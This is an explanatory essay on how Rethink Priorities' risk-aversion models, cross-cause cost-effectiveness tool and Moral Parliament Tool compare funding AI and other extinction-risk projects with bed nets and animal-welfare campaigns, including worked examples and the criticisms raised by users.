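Here *P₂* is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *u₂*, and so on. If *r*(*P*) = *P*, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. For a risk-averse person, *r*(*P*) lies below *P*, as with *r*(*P*) = *P*², which gives less weight to improvements that may not happen. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the weight of an outcome then depends on the probability of getting something better as well as on its own probability.

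Suppose the world is worth 100 if humanity avoids a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. With *r*(*P*) = *P*², the world is worth 0.9² × 100, or 81. A project that cuts the risk to 9% raises this to 82.81, a gain of 1.81, compared with a gain of 1 in expected value. A bed net programme that adds 1 whatever happens is worth 1 on either measure, so this kind of risk aversion favours the project that reduces the risk of catastrophe.

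Risk aversion can raise the value of preventing a catastrophe, but it lowers the value of a tiny chance of an enormous gain. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 units of value to a world that is already safe. Its expected value is 1, but its risk-weighted value is 0.001² × 1,000, or 0.001. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the introduction to the CURVE sequence, makes the same distinction.

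### Wanting to make a difference

Other donors dislike spending their own money for nothing, and dislike making things worse even more. Duffy and Clatterbuck model this by applying Buchak's formula to the change the donor causes instead of the total value of the world. They call the result difference-making risk-weighted expected utility.

In the example above, the project that cuts the risk from 10% to 9% has a 1% chance of changing the outcome. Its value is now 0.01² × 100, or 0.01, while the nets are still worth 1. With the same risk function, the project is therefore worth 1.81 to someone who fears the worst outcome and 0.01 to someone who wants to make a difference. The values differ because the first person adds the percentage point to a 90% chance of survival, where the squared function is steep, while the second adds it to zero, where the function is almost flat.

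Squaring is a strong form of risk aversion. Duffy sets the level by asking how likely saving 1,000 people must be before a donor prefers that gamble to saving 10 people for certain. A donor who maximises expected value needs a 1% chance, one with Duffy's low level of difference-making risk aversion needs 3%, and one with her moderate level needs 5%. If *r* is a power of *P*, a donor who needs 3% has *r*(*P*) = *P*^1.31. For this donor, the 1% chance of saving 1,200 people is worth as much as saving 2.8 people for certain, and the 99% chance of saving 10 is worth as much as saving 9.9.

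Even this mild aversion can make a $100 million risk project not worth doing, because the project's chance of preventing a catastrophe is so small. In scenario 4, that chance is about 1 in 60,000, and raising it to the power 1.31 leaves about 3% of its original weight. The chance of causing a catastrophe counts for about 130% of its original weight, because losses are at the bottom of the ranking. The project is therefore worth doing only if it is roughly 40 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause an equally large one. That ratio is about 30 in scenario 4 and about 4 in scenario 3.

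Duffy also uses weighted linear utility theory, following a 2023 paper by Bottomley and Williamson. This theory weights each change by its size, not its rank. In general form, with *d* for a change, *p* for its probability and *w* for its weight:

**value = sum of (p × w × d) ÷ sum of (p × w)**

This theory gives low weights to large gains and high weights to losses. Suppose the weight is 1 for no change, 0.6 for a gain of 100 and 1.4 for a loss of 100. A 1% chance of the gain is then worth about 0.6, and a 1% chance of the loss is worth about −1.4. The theory values small chances of success more highly than the ranked version, which valued the same 1% chance of gaining 100 at 0.01 with the squared function.

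### Disliking unknown probabilities

Duffy concedes that it may be too demanding to give credit only for preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Her third difference-making model counts any reduction in risk at its expected value, so a project that lowers the risk by one basis point gets credit for that reduction. But nobody knows how much the project lowers the risk.

People who are averse to ambiguity would rather bet on a coin than on an event whose probability they can only guess. To model this, Duffy generates many estimates of a project's expected value and combines them with extra weight on the worst. Suppose there are three equally credible estimates for a risk project, −50, 0 and 200, and three for nets, 18, 19 and 20. The risk project has the higher average, 50 compared with 19. But if the worst estimate gets a weight of 1/2, the middle one 1/3 and the best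 1/6, the risk project is worth 8.3 and the nets are worth 18.7.

She also applies this adjustment on top of the model for avoiding the worst, because the results there depend heavily on uncertain background risks.

### What happens to the order

The table shows some of Duffy's results on a scale of powers of ten. A score of 2 means 100 risk-weighted units of value per $1,000, and a score of 3 means 1,000 units. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column, because the units can differ between models.

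| Project | Expected value | Avoiding the worst | Difference-making, by rank | Difference-making, by size | Expected difference, mild ambiguity aversion | Expected difference, stronger ambiguity aversion | Avoiding the worst, with ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp ammonia, Rethink Priorities' ranges | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Cage-free, Rethink Priorities' ranges | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
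| Scenario 7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Scenario 9 | 2.9 | 2.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 | 2.3 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Scenario 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Cage-free, low ranges | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Bed nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Scenario 1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 | −0.2 |

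Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but scenario 9 combines a small chance of a very large success with a considerable chance of backfire. A donor who only wants to avoid the worst outcomes gives both a score of 2.1. For a donor who wants to make a difference, scenario 9 is much worse than doing nothing, and the same is true under stronger ambiguity aversion.

The estimate for nets barely changes from column to column, so nets rise in the ranking whenever the risk projects fall. When difference-making risk aversion is based on rank, nets beat all nine scenarios that Duffy doesn't call implausible. Cage-free campaigns are the most reliable of the highly cost-effective options. In the companion report, their estimated effect is harmful only at the highest level of size-weighted risk aversion, where a small chance that the campaigns hurt hens outweighs the likely benefit.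 Shrimp projects lose more value under risk aversion because shrimp may not be sentient. For a donor who needs a 5% chance of saving the 1,000 people, the ammonia project is probably within a factor of ten of nets.

Two of Duffy's results are puzzling. First, scenario 7 has the same chances of success and backfire as scenario 4 and removes more risk, so it should score at least as well under rank-based difference-making risk aversion, but it scores −1.2 against scenario 4's 0.3. The most likely explanation is noise, since the simulation has to estimate the effects of extremely rare events. Second, Duffy writes that aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes, as the simple gamble suggests, but the table shows the opposite for nets. With that aversion, scenario 7 falls from 44 times as cost-effective as nets to about six times. Duffy's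 model is more complicated than the gamble, with eight states of the world that combine an existential catastrophe with the suffering of hens and shrimp, so the gamble's result need not hold there.

The companion report also includes projects whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. These beat the best animal projects by five to 100 times, both on expected value and for a donor who only wants to avoid the worst outcomes. However, a donor who needs a 3% chance in the gamble over 1,000 lives would support none of the report's existential risk projects, however long their effects last. Risk aversion also changes rankings within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with a 24% chance of success is about as good as nets on expected value, but it loses at least half its value under low to moderate difference-making risk aversion.

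Clatterbuck advises people choosing between existential risk projects to consider the chance of backfire as well as the possible benefit. If the expected reduction in risk is very large, a project can be worth funding even with a small chance of success and a fair chance of harm. If the expected reduction is more realistic, the chance of harm can decide whether the project is worth funding.

### Corrections and criticisms

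Duffy corrected both reports in November 2023. The model of shrimp stunning had assumed that 50% to 100% of the shrimp that reach slaughter age die before slaughter, when she had meant 0% to 50%. Fixing this raised the estimate from about 30 to 38 DALYs per $1,000. A reader also pointed out that her figure for the yearly burden of malaria, 63 million DALYs, included neglected tropical diseases, and that malaria alone causes about 46 million. She had used that figure only in the model for avoiding the worst, and changing it made no appreciable difference. She also replaced the whole-number scores in her summary table with decimals. Under the old system, projects worth 110 and 900 units had the same score.

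The most damaging comment on the few-generations report concerns farm animals. Saving human lives increases the demand for meat, and the commenter estimated that the suffering of farmed animals worldwide is 4.64 times as large as human happiness. By that estimate, saving a random person lowers total welfare in the near term. The commenter asked Rethink Priorities to work out when saving lives is good after counting these effects. The problem is worse for existential risk than for bed nets, because preventing extinction preserves the whole farming system. Duffy's model ignores animals whenever it values humanity's survival. A donor who accepts her higher hen weights can't consistently do that, though whether preventing extinction is good would also depend on how long factory farming lasts and what its animals' lives are like.

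Another reader objected to using DALYs as a common unit. Since 2010, DALY weights have been designed to measure health, not wellbeing, so pain relief for a dying cancer patient may avert almost no DALYs even though it helps the patient greatly. Converting a hen's relief into DALYs could mislead for the same reason. A third reader argued that risk aversion in economics comes from the falling value of extra income, and so has little meaning for other kinds of loss. That objection doesn't apply to Buchak's theory, which describes an attitude to the gamble itself.

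One commenter rejected the idea of crediting a project only when it prevents a catastrophe. The commenter argued that donors should judge projects by how they change the probabilities, because donors have to decide before the outcome is known and nobody can ever know whether a piece of research prevented a catastrophe. The commenter also suspected that some of this risk aversion is a wish to look sensible, since friends may think a donor foolish for backing a project that fails. If the commenter is right, only the expected-difference models remain for donors who care about making a difference. In those models, even with stronger ambiguity aversion, scenarios 4 and 7 are worth about 8 and 40 times as much as nets, and scenarios 1 and 9 are still below zero.

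## Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model

Duffy wrote the scenarios in her reports, but in November 2023 Rethink Priorities released a web tool that lets anyone write their own. The tool, called the cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM), covers global health, farm animals and extinction risk, and users can change most of its numbers. Duffy and Michael Dickens were among the eight people who built it. Their colleague Derek Shiller wrote the overview and answered most of the questions about it on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rethink Priorities calls the tool inadequate for definitive comparisons and presents its results as one piece of evidence to weigh with others.

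### What goes in and what comes out

For each input, the user enters a range of values and chooses the shape of the distribution. The tool supplies default ranges. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation with 150,000 samples and outputs the average number of DALYs averted per $1,000, with the spread around it.

The CCM also randomly determines whether some events happen in each sample. If a campaign has a 30% chance of failing, it fails in about 30% of the samples and has its full value in the rest. Multiplying every result by 0.7 would give the same average, but it wouldn't show how often the money achieves nothing, which a risk-averse donor needs to know.

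The model reports DALYs per $1,000 instead of cost per DALY because the cost per DALY is infinite in samples where a project has no effect. The model originally showed both. A user noticed that it gave cash transfers a median cost of $1.54 per DALY, although 90% of the simulations fell between $406 and $889. Shiller guessed that the $1.54 was a mislabeled median of DALYs per $1,000, and said the team would drop the cost figures.

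Each field has its own sub-model. The one for global health is the simplest, because it takes benchmarks from GiveWell and others and puts a range around them. It puts GiveWell's bar, the cost-effectiveness a programme needs to get GiveWell funding, at 21 DALYs per $1,000, or about $48 per DALY. That is almost twice as cost-effective as the $92 per DALY for nets in the earlier hen example. Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the forum, found that the tool rated cash transfers at about 2 DALYs per $1,000, while GiveWell's estimates implied 1.2. Shiller replied that these benchmarks might be out of date and are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

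The animal sub-model multiplies the number of animals farmed, the share that a campaign reaches, the improvement in their welfare and how long it lasts, and divides by the cost. It then adjusts for the probability that the species is sentient and for its welfare range, with defaults from the Moral Weight Project. Hen campaigns score about 714 DALYs per $1,000, a project to lower ammonia in shrimp ponds 397, and a shrimp slaughter project 10. One commenter was surprised that hens scored higher than flies even when a fly counted as much as a human. Duffy explained that the tool uses current numbers of farmed flies, which are probably much lower than future numbers.

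Some of the animal inputs had errors or were hard to check. The default range for how long shrimp suffer at slaughter was about 0.003 to 0.25 seconds, because the tool labelled a range in years as hours. After Shiller fixed the units, the range was half a minute to 37 minutes, still well below the three hours of disabling-equivalent pain that Rethink Priorities had estimated elsewhere for shrimp that die in ice slurry. Shiller could not say exactly where the default range came from, because Duffy had since left.

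A separate module estimates the value of research on global health and animal welfare. Suppose a study costs $200,000 and has a 20% chance of moving $5 million from programmes that avert 20 DALYs per $1,000 to programmes that avert 30. The expected gain is 10,000 DALYs averted. Spending the $200,000 directly on the first programmes would avert 4,000, so the study's net expected gain is 6,000. The module does not cover research on AI or other extinction risks.

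### One AI project, step by step

Rethink Priorities put the most work into the extinction sub-model, whose largest AI project is a "misalignment megaproject". The steps below use the project's default settings as one forum user listed them, but the yearly risk, the number of years and the size of the risk reduction are illustrative.

1. The tool draws a cost from a range of $8 billion to $28 billion. Suppose it draws $18 billion.
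2. It decides whether the project has any effect. The default chance of no effect is 97.3%.
3. If there is an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good. The project therefore helps in 1.89% of all samples and does harm in 0.81%.
4. The tool changes the yearly extinction risk by a proportion. Suppose AI carries a risk of 0.2% a year for 30 years, or 5.8% in total. If the project removes a sixth of the yearly risk, the total falls to 4.9%, a cut of about one percentage point. By default, a backfire raises the risk by 30% as much as a success lowers it, or about 0.3 points.
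5. The tool decides whether humanity dies out. When the project succeeds, humanity would have survived anyway in about 94% of samples and dies out regardless in about 5%. The project makes the difference in the remaining 1%.
6. The tool counts the life-years gained or lost. By default it stops after a thousand years, in 3023, and the Earth's capacity limits the population. Eight billion people living for a thousand years have 8 trillion life-years, or about 440,000 for each $1,000 spent.

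With these numbers, the project saves humanity in about 28 of the 150,000 samples and destroys it in about four. The average is 73 DALYs per $1,000. The expected cut in risk is about 1.65 basis points, or 0.09 basis points per $1 billion. This is just below the range of 0.1 to 10 that Clatterbuck reports as typical among researchers.

The model takes AI risk as a yearly rate at step 4. Users can set different rates for several "risk eras", so they can model a time of perils by setting low rates for the later eras. Rethink Priorities does not name a published forecast as the source of the AI defaults. Shiller told Grilo that the default parameters were team members' best guesses, that the process for choosing them "wasn't always principled or systematic", and that he would like to publish justifications. The team had originally wanted defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion,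 but could not agree on them.

A user can replace the example's yearly risk of 0.2% with a published forecast. The project's score in the example is almost proportional to this risk. At 0.2%, the project scores more than three times GiveWell's bar of 21 DALYs averted per $1,000. At the 0.04% a year implied by the tournament experts' forecast for 2100, it averts about 15 DALYs per $1,000, and at the superforecasters' 0.005% it averts about 2. Both are below the bar.

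### What the default projects score

Two users published lists of the tool's estimates. The first also gave the lowest and highest scores under the tool's risk-averse weightings, which use methods like those in Duffy's reports.

| Project, DALYs per $1,000 | First user | Range under the weightings | Grilo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 | 16 to 21 | 21 |
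| Good global health programme | 39 | 31 to 39 | 39 |
| Generic shrimp project | 7.8 | 0 to 8 | 9 |
| Generic carp project | 36 | 2 to 36 | 37 |
| Generic chicken campaign | 719 | 221 to 717 | 714 |
| Portfolio of biorisk projects | 132 | 0 to 132 | 5,919 |
| Nanotech safety megaproject | 73 | −10 to 73 | 3,199 |
| AI misalignment megaproject | 154 | −56 to 154 | 1,611 |
| Small AI misalignment project | not listed | not listed | 1,718 |
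| Small AI misuse project | not listed | not listed | 269,000 |

The two lists agree closely on global health, carp and hens, but Grilo's score for the AI megaproject is ten times as high as the first list's. Hens score almost five times as high as the megaproject in the first list, while the megaproject scores more than twice as high as hens in Grilo's. Grilo warned that the existential risk results change from run to run, though he thought his had the right order of magnitude. The team may also have changed the defaults between the two lists.

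The AI misuse score of 269,000 DALYs averted per $1,000 looks far too high. Lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves an expected 800 million life-years over a thousand years, so a project that does this for $1 billion averts 800 DALYs per $1,000. If all the value came from preventing extinction within the thousand years, the score would require a reduction of more than 300 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy calls her scenarios with reductions of 50 basis points or more per $1 billion implausible, apart from one with a small chance of success. The tool also counts catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity, which could explain part of the score.

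Nearly all the first user's risk-averse scores for the AI megaproject were negative. The traced example shows why. For a donor with Duffy's low level of difference-making risk aversion, the 1-in-5,300 chance of saving humanity is given only about 7% of its weight, while the chance of destroying it is given slightly more than its full weight. The project's value therefore falls from 73 DALYs per $1,000 to about −8, even though it is almost eight times as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. The user concluded that it is important to reduce uncertainty about whether a project helps or harms.

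Duffy said she based the moderate level of risk aversion, at which a donor needs a 5% chance, on her own intuition and a Twitter poll in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than 5%. That is weak evidence for a setting that can make a project's score negative.

Nuño Sempere thought the defaults for AI safety were too pessimistic, and that anyone with $8 billion could do better than a 3% chance of having an effect. Shiller replied that money may not solve the problem, because alignment could be so hard that no amount is enough or so easy that the money isn't needed. Even between those extremes, he said, persuading developers to adopt a solution would be difficult. But he thought it plausible that the megaproject should have a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good, since a few billion dollars "is likely to shake things up". Both changes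 would raise the chance of harm.

Another commenter asked why the megaproject is more likely to have no effect than the small AI project, when more money should make both success and backfire more likely. The developers agreed with the reasoning and said they would probably update the templates.

### Why the average can change sign

When the model assumes a long future, the average cost-effectiveness of a project to reduce extinction risk switches between positive and negative from one run to the next, even with 150,000 samples. Rethink Priorities says the average stabilizes only after billions of samples.

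One cause is that the project almost never makes a difference. Dan Keys, a commenter, guessed that a typical project has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. At that rate, a run of 150,000 samples would contain 1.5 such cases on average, and about 22% of runs would contain none. A user would need about 100 cases, or ten million samples, to estimate that chance to within 10%.

The other cause is that the size of the future varies enormously between samples. When one sample outweighs all the others together, the average has the same sign as that sample. Shiller's rule of thumb is that if a project backfires in a quarter of cases, about a quarter of runs will have a negative average. In the traced example, about one in nine of the decisive samples is harmful, so with a very long future about one run in nine would have a negative average.

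Even with the thousand-year cutoff, rare samples dominate the results. In the first user's run, the 150 most extreme samples supplied 82% of the AI megaproject's 154 DALYs per $1,000, and the middle 99.9% of samples supplied the other 27 DALYs. Rethink Priorities was surprised to find that unlikely combinations of extreme values also supplied much of the expected value of less speculative projects. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the ends of each range, where users have the least evidence.

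Keys suggested avoiding the noise by splitting the calculation:

**expected gain = (chance of averting extinction − chance of causing it) × average value of the future**

A user can calculate the bracket from the inputs without simulation. In the traced example it is 0.0165%. All 150,000 samples can then go towards estimating the value of the future. After the release, Dickens wrote code that calculates some results exactly instead of sampling them, but he hadn't tried running the CCM on it because much of the CCM's code depends on samples. Shiller defended simulation as more flexible, since some parts of the model, such as the time to extinction over several risk eras, would be hard to solve directly.

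### Speed and survival time

If users move the cutoff beyond 3023, the population is no longer limited to what the Earth can support. Rethink Priorities assumes that people eventually spread to other stars at the same constant speed in every direction. Humanity then fills a growing sphere. If the speed is *s*, the number of inhabitable star systems per unit of volume is *d* and each has *n* people, the population after *t* years is (4π ÷ 3) × (*s* × *t*)³ × *d* × *n*. Adding up the years until extinction at time *T* gives:

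**life-years = (π ÷ 3) × s³ × T⁴ × d × n**

If humanity spreads through space ten times as fast, the total value of its future is multiplied by 1,000. Surviving ten times as long multiplies it by 10,000, and having ten times as many people per star multiplies it by ten. This fits the developers' finding that the time to extinction and the speed of expansion matter most, and that the value of an individual life makes little difference. If the yearly extinction risk is constant, the expected total is inversely proportional to the fourth power of that risk, so halving the assumed long-run risk makes the future worth 16 times as much.

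The formula also suggests an exception. Shiller said a user who expects a quintillion digital minds around each star can enter that number. Someone unsure whether the right figure is a quintillion or a billion has a billionfold uncertainty, which matters as much as a thousandfold difference in speed. He added that the option to represent digital people this way was a last-minute choice.

Rethink Priorities concludes that including even a small chance of fast expansion to other stars gives projects that reduce extinction risk an extremely high expected value, "practically no matter how unlikely it is". The values are high because nobody can rule out such expansion, not because there is evidence that it will happen.

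### Correlations that could reverse the ranking

The tool draws each input independently, though some are probably correlated in reality. The developers give the example that if projects were more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value of reducing extinction risk might be massively negative.

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a fast one whose future is worth 1,000 and a slow one whose future is worth 1. A project helps in 70% of cases and does equal harm in 30%. If the chance of harm is the same in both worlds, the average gain is (0.7 − 0.3) × 500.5, or about 200. Now suppose the overall chance of harm is still 30%, but every backfire happens in the fast world, where the chance of harm is therefore 60%. The gain is then −200 in the fast world and 1 in the slow world, for an average of about −100.

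The result depends on how large a backfire is. By default, a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good, and the same correlation cuts the average from about 305 to 110, which is still positive. A user who doubts that default has more reason to worry about correlations. Keys's shortcut would not account for them either, because it multiplies two averages.

In Rethink Priorities' second example, a high moral weight for shrimp would also make digital minds seem more likely. Shrimp projects and AI safety would then both be worth more in the same worlds, which could change how they compare. Rethink Priorities was not confident in any particular correlation, but thought the possibility should make people hesitate to accept the rankings.

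A related problem affects comparisons between projects in the same field, because the tool draws shared inputs separately for each project. If shrimp have a 40% chance of being sentient, then in 48% of paired samples they would be sentient for one shrimp project and not for the other. The comparison would therefore overstate the uncertainty about which project is better. One of the developers said an earlier version stored the draws to prevent this.

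### What users objected to

Caleb, a commenter who praised the tool's ambition, thought its creators underestimated how many people would keep the default values. He thought the defaults were far from his own views and from the average view of people in effective altruism who have thought hard about the subject. Shiller called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults based on different people's views. The team had often chosen a middle option where people disagreed.

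The thousand-year cutoff was one of those compromises. A commenter pointed out that it is too short for people who care about the whole future and several times too long for the common-sense case Duffy tested. The choice affects the ranking. In the traced example, cutting the horizon to 150 years lowers the AI project from 73 DALYs per $1,000, which is above GiveWell's bar, to 11, which is about half of it.

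Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the model's defaults undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20, because advanced technology could support vastly more happy lives. Shiller accepted that the model underestimates the value of the far future, but said users could extend the cutoff, speed up expansion and raise the population per star. Users can't model growth faster than cubic, or beings whose lives go better than human ones. Shiller guessed that the expected value of surviving into the far future is infinite or undefined, in which case no choice of defaults would give a sensible average.

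Extending the cutoff also makes the comparison less fair, because it adds value to extinction projects but none to nets or hen campaigns, whose long-term effects the model leaves out. Grilo therefore saw little use in comparing the two groups with the tool. Stein-Perlman agreed that the true ratio is nothing like 10^20, mostly because health and animal charities have long-term effects too. Shiller explained that the model leaves these effects out because they would add a lot of noise and because the choice of which ones to include might determine the answer.

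Several users noticed that the tool treats existential risk and extinction risk as the same thing. Shiller said that it separates extinction from smaller catastrophes, but doesn't model outcomes that people survive but that are as bad as extinction, such as permanent disempowerment. This matters more for AI than for most other risks, because many AI forecasts, including Carlsmith's, cover futures that people survive. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, guessed that the total existential risk might be 30%, with only a 0.1% chance that nobody is left who could use the resources of the far future. He thought the important question was who ends up in control, which the tool has no input for.

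Rethink Priorities also assumes that a project changes the risk only for a few decades. Caleb objected that a project that helps build a safe superintelligence could lower the risk for a very long time. Shiller suggested setting a very low risk after the next century and treating the project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that period. Other projects may raise the risk later. Shiller gave a pause in AI development as an example and said the model can't represent it.

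Grilo also found it odd that, under the default settings, a small project to prevent natural disasters scored 1,558 DALYs per $1,000, close to the two AI misalignment projects, although many people think natural disasters are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Shiller replied that most of the project's value over the thousand years comes from preventing disasters far smaller than extinction. He saw nothing obviously wrong with that, but advised people to put very little trust in any project's default settings.

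### After the release

The team planned to publish the source code, improve the defaults, keep using the tool to assess its own research projects and let users draw billions of samples. Shiller said some organisations had looked at the model closely and discussed its results with the team, but he couldn't name them. It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the model. Rethink Priorities now bases its Cross-Cause Fund on a newer model that scores whole funds using the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support.

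## The Moral Parliament Tool and the Portfolio Builder

The cross-cause model ranks projects, but *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence* explains that Rethink Priorities never meant it to show how a donor should split a budget of, say, $1 million. Rethink Priorities therefore released beta versions of two tools for that purpose in 2024. The Moral Parliament Tool, which Shiller announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in July, is for people who are unsure which moral view is right. The Portfolio Builder is for people who are unsure how quickly returns diminish or how much risk to accept.

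### How a worldview scores a project

In the Moral Parliament Tool, a worldview is a set of weights, where 1 means full importance and 0 means none. The weights cover which beings matter, whether future people count as much as people alive today, whether preventing bad things matters more than creating good ones, what kinds of value count, and how much risk to take. The tool's Kantian worldview, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, gives weight to justice but not pleasure, and is highly risk-averse.

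Each project has matching numbers for where its benefits go, plus a scale, which is the good it would do if it succeeded and someone fully valued all of it. Leaving risk aside, the tool multiplies:

**score = scale × match on beneficiaries × match on time × match on type of effect × match on type of value**

A match is the sum of the project's shares, each multiplied by the worldview's weight for it. Suppose 90% of a project's benefits go to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, and the worldview's weights for these groups are 1 and 0.3. The match is 0.93. If 20% of the benefits go to people alive today and 80% to future people, and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the match on time is 0.6. If the project's scale is 1,000 and it matches fully on everything else, its score is 1,000 × 0.93 × 0.6 = 558. Under a worldview that ignores future people but is otherwise the same, the score would be 186.

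The tool comes with 19 hypothetical projects. Rethink Priorities lists three as aimed at global catastrophic risks: Pandemics No More, an AI project, and the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. The others include a tuberculosis programme, hen and shrimp campaigns, cash transfers and Artists without Borders.

### Where the AI risk estimate goes

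The tool has no input for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Users enter a project's scale on one screen and, in a Risk tab, the chances that the project achieves that scale, does much better, does nothing or backfires. They have to include the AI risk in one of these numbers, which they can do in two ways.

If success means averting a catastrophe, the scale is the whole value of the future and the chance of success is *p* × *r* from the common formula. With a 5% risk and a project that removes a thousandth of it, that chance is 1 in 20,000. If success only means achieving the project's immediate goal, such as getting a law passed, the chance might be 10%. The scale then has to include both the risk and how much the law would lower it.

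Rethink Priorities uses both meanings in the launch post. It uses the first when it discusses the Cassandra Fund's scale as the value of a future that the fund has saved. But it also says that with a 10% chance of success and no downsides, about half the worldviews would rank the fund first even at a fairly modest scale. A 10% chance of averting extinction would be 1,000 basis points, more than three times the total risk of extinction from AI in the tournament experts' forecast, so that example only makes sense with the second meaning.

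The default scales don't come from a forecast either. Rethink Priorities chose them because they produced intuitive rankings. The Cassandra Fund's scale is over 1,000 times the tuberculosis project's and over ten times the shrimp project's. In *Taking Uncertainty Seriously (or, Why Tools Matter)*, Rethink Priorities defends general tools because people without them find it easier to make ad hoc assumptions. Choosing scales that make the rankings look right seems to be an ad hoc assumption too, so the default ranking of an AI project isn't independent evidence about how good AI safety is.

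In the formula, raising the scale tenfold also multiplies the benefits to people alive today by ten. The launch post uses a worldview that counts only benefits to people alive today to show that some views ignore the size of the future. Unless none of the benefits go to people alive today, this is true in the tool only if the user also lowers their share when raising the scale. In the example above, someone who thinks the future is ten times as valuable should raise the scale from 1,000 to 8,200 and cut the share that goes to living people from 20% to 2.4%.

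The tool attaches beliefs about facts to projects, and its worldviews contain only values and attitudes to risk. One parliament therefore can't easily include both a delegate who puts AI risk at 20% and one who puts it at 0.1%.

### Rules for combining worldviews

The user gives each worldview delegates in the parliament in proportion to their credence in it, so someone split evenly between Kantianism and common sense might choose ten of each. The user then picks an aggregation method, a rule that turns the delegates' scores into one allocation. Rethink Priorities' supplement *Metanormative Methods* explains the options.

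| Rule | What it picks | Can one worldview's very large numbers decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Whatever the worldview with the highest credence prefers | No, but that worldview decides everything |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | The allocation with the highest average score, weighted by credence | Yes |
| Maximin | The allocation whose lowest score from any worldview is highest | Yes, if a worldview gives an extremely low score |
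| Approval voting | The allocation that the most delegates find good enough | No |
| Ranked choice voting | The project left after repeatedly dropping the one with the fewest first choices and passing on its votes | No |
| Borda | The project with the best balance of wins and losses against the others, weighted by credence | No |
| Moral Marketplace | The sum of what the worldviews choose when each spends its own share of the budget | No |
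| Nash bargaining | The best deal for all worldviews, starting from the Moral Marketplace | No |

The supplement compares the rules using a village that wants to clear a forest to feed its people, although the monkeys there would starve. Someone has 40% credence in a view that puts the monkeys' survival first, and 30% in each of two views that favour clearing. Under My Favorite Theory, the forest is saved, although 60% of the person's credence is against saving it. The rule's result also depends on how finely theories are divided. If the 40% view were split into two variants at 20% each, a view that favours clearing would come out on top.

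Maximizing expected choiceworthiness applies ordinary expected value to moral theories. Its weakness is fanaticism. Someone with a tiny credence that felling a tree is as bad as killing many people would end up protecting trees, because the stakes on that view are so large. Maximin is even more prone to fanaticism because it ignores credence entirely once a view is in the parliament.

Under approval voting, delegates approve any allocation they consider at least 80% as valuable as their ideal one. Extreme views tend to lose because their delegates approve few allocations besides their favourite. The rule also ignores how strongly delegates feel, so an option that 50% find merely acceptable beats one that 45% think is by far the best.

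In Nash bargaining, each worldview spends its own share of the budget if they don't reach a deal. A deal has to leave every worldview better off than that, and the rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains. Suppose two worldviews have $100 each. The first gives project A 10 points per dollar, B 6 and C nothing, and the second gives C 10, B 6 and A nothing. Alone, each gets 1,000 points, but if they pool their money on B, each gets 1,200. If B were worth only 4 points per dollar, pooling would give each 800, so they would refuse. A shared second choice therefore has to be more than half as good as the first, and Rethink Priorities expects few such projects to appeal to both people focused on animals and people focused on the long-term future. The supplement also describes bets and loans between worldviews, which the tool can't model.

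### A parliament of three worldviews

The example below uses three projects: Lawyers for Chickens, Pandemics No More and the Tuberculosis Initiative. Pandemics No More stands in for any project that reduces existential risk, including AI safety, because the arithmetic is the same. The first row is rounded output from the tool, and the other two worldviews are invented.

| Worldview | Credence | Hens | Pandemics | Tuberculosis |
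|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfarist consequentialism (everyone's welfare counts, present or future, human or not) | 40% | 137 | 113 | 54 |
| Only people alive today | 30% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly animals | 30% | 100 | 20 | 20 |

By default, the tool assumes diminishing returns, with value rising as the square root of spending. The example assumes that a worldview values an allocation by multiplying each project's score by the square root of its share of the budget and adding the results. A worldview spending alone would then divide its money in proportion to the squares of the scores, so a project with twice the score would get four times the money.

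This table gives the resulting percentages for hens, pandemics and tuberculosis, in that order, when the pandemic project's scale changes.

| Rule | Scale ÷ 10 | Original scale | Scale × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | 86 / 1 / 13 | 54 / 37 / 8 | 1 / 98 / 0 |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | 68 / 0 / 31 | 55 / 20 / 25 | 3 / 96 / 1 |
| Moral Marketplace | 63 / 0 / 37 | 50 / 16 / 34 | 7 / 63 / 30 |
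| Ranked choice voting | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

If the user's scale includes the AI risk estimate, as the second meaning of success requires, the scale changes in proportion to that estimate. The tournament experts' forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', so switching between the two forecasts moves an AI project nearly as far as one step in this table.

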